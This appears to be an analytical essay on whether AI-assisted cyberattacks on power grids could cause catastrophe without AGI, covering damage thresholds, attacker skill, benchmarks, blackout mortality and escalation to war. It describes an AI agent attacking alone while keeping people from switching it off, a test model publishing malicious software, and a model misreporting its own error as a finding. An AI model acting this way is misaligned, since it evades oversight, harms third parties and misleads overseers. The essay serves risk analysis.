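The most serious objection to the lower threshold is that a $10 billion attack on the grid may be almost as hard to test for as the larger attack. It would still have to be hundreds of times larger than the 2015 attack in Ukraine, and would probably take several kinds of skill and more than one target, which is GovAI's complaint about the larger attack. The objection has some force, and GovAI says only that the lower threshold "may" be more useful. But attackers could do $10 billion of damage without wrecking heavy machinery or holding off repair crews for a week, and tests of AI agents have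 barely covered those two abilities. Existing tests are therefore better evidence about the smaller attack than the larger one.

A lower threshold also triggers costly safeguards sooner, and these burden defenders too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that setting a threshold for hacking requires knowing how much harm already occurs and which abilities would plausibly increase it. It cites an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. One extra $10 billion attack every ten years would add an average of $1 billion a year, or 0.2% of the central estimate. That financial loss alone would hardly justify withholding a model that helps companies fix their software, though deaths in a blackout would strengthen the case for withholding it.

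GovAI's proposal would work better if the threshold specified the attacker as well as the damage. Russian military hackers caused $10 billion of damage in 2017 without AI, so a model that helped them do it again would change much less than one that let a small criminal group do the same.

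## Does this route to catastrophe really not need AGI?

Russian military hackers who wanted to repeat NotPetya could use AI for a few tedious jobs, whereas a small criminal group would depend on it for nearly everything. The AI therefore has to be more general when the attackers can do less of the planning themselves.

### A skilled team with AI as a tool

A skilled team chooses the targets, understands the equipment and decides when to strike. It uses AI to find flaws, write exploits and search stolen documents. These tasks require very little general ability from the AI. A program that could only read code and find mistakes in it would be useful to the team.

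Even states don't always use the best models. The Center for AI Safety cites an August 2026 Bloomberg report that state-sponsored Chinese hackers using AI can launch more than twice as many attacks as before. According to Taiwanese researchers, the hackers mostly use DeepSeek, a Chinese model that is less capable than its rivals but cheap to run and less likely to refuse malicious requests.

AI makes the difference only if the team would have failed without it. Suppose a state has enough hackers and engineers to prepare attacks on 50 power companies but needs to hit 100. If AI doubled their output, it would turn a failure into a catastrophe. This is more likely to be true of a middling state than a leading one, which may already have enough people. So this kind of catastrophe doesn't require AGI, but AI's role in it is modest, because a larger budget could have had the same effect.

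### An unskilled attacker

An attacker who can't tell a good plan from a bad one needs an AI that gets things right without supervision. How much the AI must know depends on the attack. A worm like NotPetya may be enough to cause $10 billion of damage, and an AI with only programming and hacking skills might help build one. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page lists a separate July 2026 risk assessment, by John Halstead and Luca Righetti, of AI that helps attackers develop such worms.

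A $100 billion attack on the grid would require far more. The attacker would supply the money, the computers and the willingness to attack, and the AI would do nearly all the thinking, from choosing the targets to changing the plan when something went wrong.

Unskilled attackers are also likely to depend on open-weight models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate in *The Epoch Brief* that these models are six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity.

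### An agent acting alone

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that a cyberattack, unlike a chemical, biological or nuclear one, can take place entirely on computers. In theory, AI agents could carry one out with no human involvement. The paper adds that the path to harm is less direct, because the damage depends on what the attackers hit.

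An agent could therefore attack alone without hands, but it would need more general ability than an agent with a human sponsor. Besides planning the attack, it would have to find computers to run on and keep people from switching it off. It would also need a reason to attack, such as a badly specified task or a goal its makers didn't intend.

Accidents require much less ability. During a test in 2026, one of Anthropic's models published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. If an agent released a self-spreading program, it could do great damage that neither a person nor an AI had planned.

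### If an AI can run the attack, is it AGI?

Attacking a hundred power companies takes months of planning, engineering judgement and the ability to adapt. An AI that could do all of this unaided could probably also manage a building project or run a shipping company. It might then match skilled people across nearly all cognitive work, in which case it would be AGI and this would not be a route to catastrophe without AGI. GovAI's finding that operational capacity is the main constraint strengthens this objection, because it means that broad competence is mainly what attackers lack.

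The attack needs only some kinds of cognitive work, so this route technically doesn't require AGI. An AI might be superb at hacking, engineering and logistics and still be poor at law, teaching or medicine. The counterexample is useful as a warning to people who expect no catastrophe before AGI, but it gives them little extra time if the danger arrives only when AI is almost AGI.

A better reply is that AI's abilities are so uneven that a model could become dangerous in one field while still failing at ordinary work in others. Tests of ordinary work support this.

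### Epoch AI's test of real work

In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. It graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They stress that a model that meets 65% of the requirements has still failed the task, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

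The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An agent attacking a power station could ruin the attack in the same way, by mistaking its own error for a fact about the station.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the employee standard on any task. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over AISI's secured network in all twelve of its completed runs. This is the best single piece of evidence that a model can be extremely good at breaking into networks and still fall short of a competent office worker.

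The finding is slightly weaker evidence of the models' limits than it seems. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If Epoch removes tasks once models master them, models will tend to fail the rest. All the tasks also come from one small research organisation.

Other tests show similar results, though with slightly older models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of a set of real freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark first appeared. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes 91 tasks from projects lasting several weeks, which require a model to piece together information from thousands of scattered emails, messages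 and files. Fable 5 met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks.

Those long projects probably resemble the planning of a large attack more than any hacking test does. A saboteur can accept rougher work than a client would, since a plan doesn't have to be elegant. But the saboteur may not discover a mistake until it sets off an alarm, and so may not get the chance a client has to send back a bad draft.

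### The view that AGI has already begun

Some people think current models are already AGI. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reported in September that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games.

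In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, takes a more moderate view. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. He calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged" AGI, because it still falls well behind people at important parts of many tasks.

Two of Mollick's experiments are relevant to attacks. In one, Fable 5.2 worked out how to control an unfamiliar keyboard by reading the code of the apps that operate it. Mollick knew of no public instructions for doing this. In the other, it planned a business after considering 22 ideas and reading public agendas from 201 local governments. Mollick thought the plan was plausible, but he stopped before the model tried to run the company, and he doubted how well it would manage all the tasks involved. An attack on a hundred power companies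 would pose the same difficulty, and defenders would also be trying to stop it.

If Brockman is right, the counterexample fails by definition, but the danger is the same. If AGI has to match skilled people across nearly all cognitive work, Epoch's results show that these models don't yet qualify.

The models that are best at hacking aren't narrow either, but general systems with gaps. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives the model's scores on Epoch's index as 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. That six-point gap is larger than the four points by which GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol overall, so its abilities are uneven, but it is near the top in both fields. It is therefore reasonable to call this a route without AGI, but misleading to call it a route through narrow AI.

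### Can people or a harness supply the organisation?

A skilled team can supply the planning that a model lacks. The harder case is an attacker who has few skilled people and hopes software can take their place.

Dubber and Lazar propose dividing the work among specialised modules, with an operations module in charge. In their example, a state tells the system to disrupt another country's election. The operations module learns from stolen documents when officials will print the voter rolls, and it times the attack so that the officials can't recover. Dubber and Lazar think the remaining difficulty is more one of integration than of fundamental capability. But most of the judgement in their example comes from the operations module, so dividing up the other work hardly reduces how general that module has to be.

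A harness can still do much of the organising without any intelligence, since ordinary software can keep a list of targets, record progress at each one and start everything at the same moment. Judgement is needed when something unexpected happens, such as losing a target or finding equipment that doesn't match the plan. An attacker who wants to erase computers at as many companies as possible can skip the difficult cases, but one who needs particular substations has to deal with them.

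If a collection of models and software matched skilled people across nearly all cognitive work, it would be AGI, even if each part were narrow. So adding a harness supports the counterexample only if the whole system still has large gaps in what it can do.

The counterexample holds up fairly well at $10 billion of damage, because attackers could cause that much with a worm or a short blackout. At $100 billion, it holds for skilled teams but is doubtful for unskilled attackers and for AI agents acting alone.

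### Would other dangers come first?

GovAI argues that AI able to help lower-skilled people carry out a $100 billion grid attack would probably pose more serious risks in other fields. This is presumably because an AI that could guide a novice through months of unfamiliar engineering might also guide one through making a biological weapon. Such a weapon could do more harm than a grid attack because a pathogen can spread from person to person and repair crews can't stop it.

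This supports the objection about generality, because skills that transfer so widely are much of what people mean by general intelligence. It also suggests that the grid should not be the first concern for anyone worried about such an AI.

GovAI's point is about severity, and which danger will arrive first is less certain. Making a pathogen takes laboratory work, which an AI can explain but a novice still has to do by hand. A cyberattack takes no laboratory work, so an AI could enable unskilled people to carry out damaging cyberattacks before it enables them to make pathogens, especially if the attackers aim for $10 billion of damage instead of $100 billion.

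### Would a long blackout kill millions?

The most alarming estimates come from the EMP Commission, which the US Congress set up to study electromagnetic pulses. A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces a pulse that can damage electronics and power equipment over a huge area. *Blackout Warfare*, a book by the commission's former chief of staff, Peter Vincent Pry, extends the argument to other attacks and concludes that a long blackout could kill most Americans.

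The book quotes the commission's reasoning that without electricity, Americans would live as people did in past centuries. In the 1800s the country had fewer than 60 million people, and they had the skills and tools for that life, which Americans today lack. In 2008 the commission's chairman, William Graham, told Congress that a novelist's figure of 90% dead within a year was in the right range.

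A serious weakness of the argument is that the United States of the 1800s could have fed more people without electricity than it had. Its population was growing fast, and it exported grain. A modern country without power would still have tractors, lorries and some fuel, and other countries could send food. Critics also dispute how much damage an electromagnetic pulse would do. The Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies fund, concluded in 2019 that a pulse could black out a region but would not bring down the whole national grid. A cyberattack would probably leave more equipment intact than a pulse would.

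Past blackouts give a rough idea of the death rate:

| Blackout | Estimated deaths | Person-days without power | Deaths per million person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | 90 | 8 million | 11 |
| Texas, 2021 | 246 | up to 35 million | at least 7 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 2,975 | roughly 300 million | 10 |

These figures include some deaths that the cold or the hurricane would have caused anyway. At ten deaths per million person-days, GovAI's scenario of 100 million people without power for a week would kill about 7,000 people, and a year-long blackout of the whole United States would kill about 1.2 million. The year-long blackout would have to be more than 100 times as deadly per day to kill most Americans.

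The death rate could rise. The UK Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* entry in the national risk register rates an attack that brings down Britain's transmission system as unlikely, but warns that it could severely disrupt all other critical systems. If water treatment, hospitals and food deliveries all failed for weeks, deaths would probably rise far more than in proportion to the length of the blackout. Puerto Rico also received fuel, food and generators from the mainland, whereas a continent without power would have fewer places to turn to for help.

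Even so, Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico is the closest thing to a test. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses it to estimate the cost of an AI disaster in which hospitals, ports and other infrastructure slow drastically. Maria did about $90 billion of damage, or 87% of the island's yearly output, and left some residents without power for months. The island suffered terribly, but its society did not collapse.

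An attack that blacks out a large region for a week could therefore realistically kill thousands of people, and possibly tens of thousands if water and medical care fail too. Claims of many millions of deaths depend on an outage lasting months across a whole country with little outside help, which no cyberattack has come close to causing.

### Could a blackout start a war?

A war set off by a blackout could kill far more people than the blackout. According to Georgia Tech, someone cut power in Caracas on 3 January 2026 by manipulating the systems that control the city's electricity, while American special forces seized the Venezuelan president. After that, a government whose capital suddenly loses power has reason to suspect that an invasion has begun.

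The country under attack may also not know who is responsible. CSIS imagines power, banks, phones and air travel failing together in the United States in 2030, in an attack that seems too well coordinated for a single adversary. RAND has four times run Robot Insurgency, an exercise in which participants play senior American security officials facing a massive cyberattack during a crisis over advanced AI. In such a crisis, officials might blame a rival state for an attack that no state had ordered.

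The United States has also said it might respond to a large non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. Its 2018 nuclear policy included attacks on civilian infrastructure among the extreme circumstances in which it could consider doing so.

Suppose, for illustration, that a week-long blackout has a 1% chance of leading to a war that kills ten million people. The expected deaths from war would be 100,000, many times the 7,000 or so from the blackout. This risk depends more on how leaders react than on how much equipment the attackers destroy. A modest attack at a tense moment might be more dangerous than a larger one in calm times, and a modest attack doesn't need AGI. However, governments have usually responded to cyberattacks with restraint, and none is known to have started a war.

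### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, describes another way an infrastructure attack might lead to something worse. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A decisive risk is one abrupt event, such as a superintelligence taking over the world. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions, which weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

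Her main example is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has destroyed trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and governments watch everyone. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, distrustful people obstruct efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

An attack on infrastructure is very unlikely to be decisive in Kasirzadeh's sense, because even a terrible blackout would leave most people alive and able to rebuild. But an attack could contribute to an accumulative catastrophe, either as one of the disruptions that weaken society or as the final shock. Neither role requires AGI in principle, and Kasirzadeh says her argument also applies to narrower AI with extreme abilities.

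Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered within a few years, and the same connections helped spread vaccines and aid. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that this is a reason to monitor them and to test the idea in simulations, which she has not yet done.

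Whether small disruptions accumulate depends on how well societies recover between them. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* thought cyberattacks involving AI already cost the world more than $20 billion a year, the study's threshold for catastrophic economic harm. If so, this harm has built up through many separate crimes, without any sign of collapse. According to another comment in the study, massive attacks will still succeed, but societies will more often detect them and rebuild, as people do in earthquake zones. Repeated small attacks could leave infrastructure stronger if its owners learn from them.

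The size of the final shock also makes the accumulative path harder to use as an example of catastrophe without AGI. Blacking out three continents would take even more coordination than GovAI's $100 billion attack, which again raises the question of whether the AI would already be AGI. Under Kasirzadeh's theory, a much smaller shock could bring down a society that is already fragile enough. But a storm or an ordinary financial crisis might then do the same, and the cyberattack would explain little of the catastrophe.
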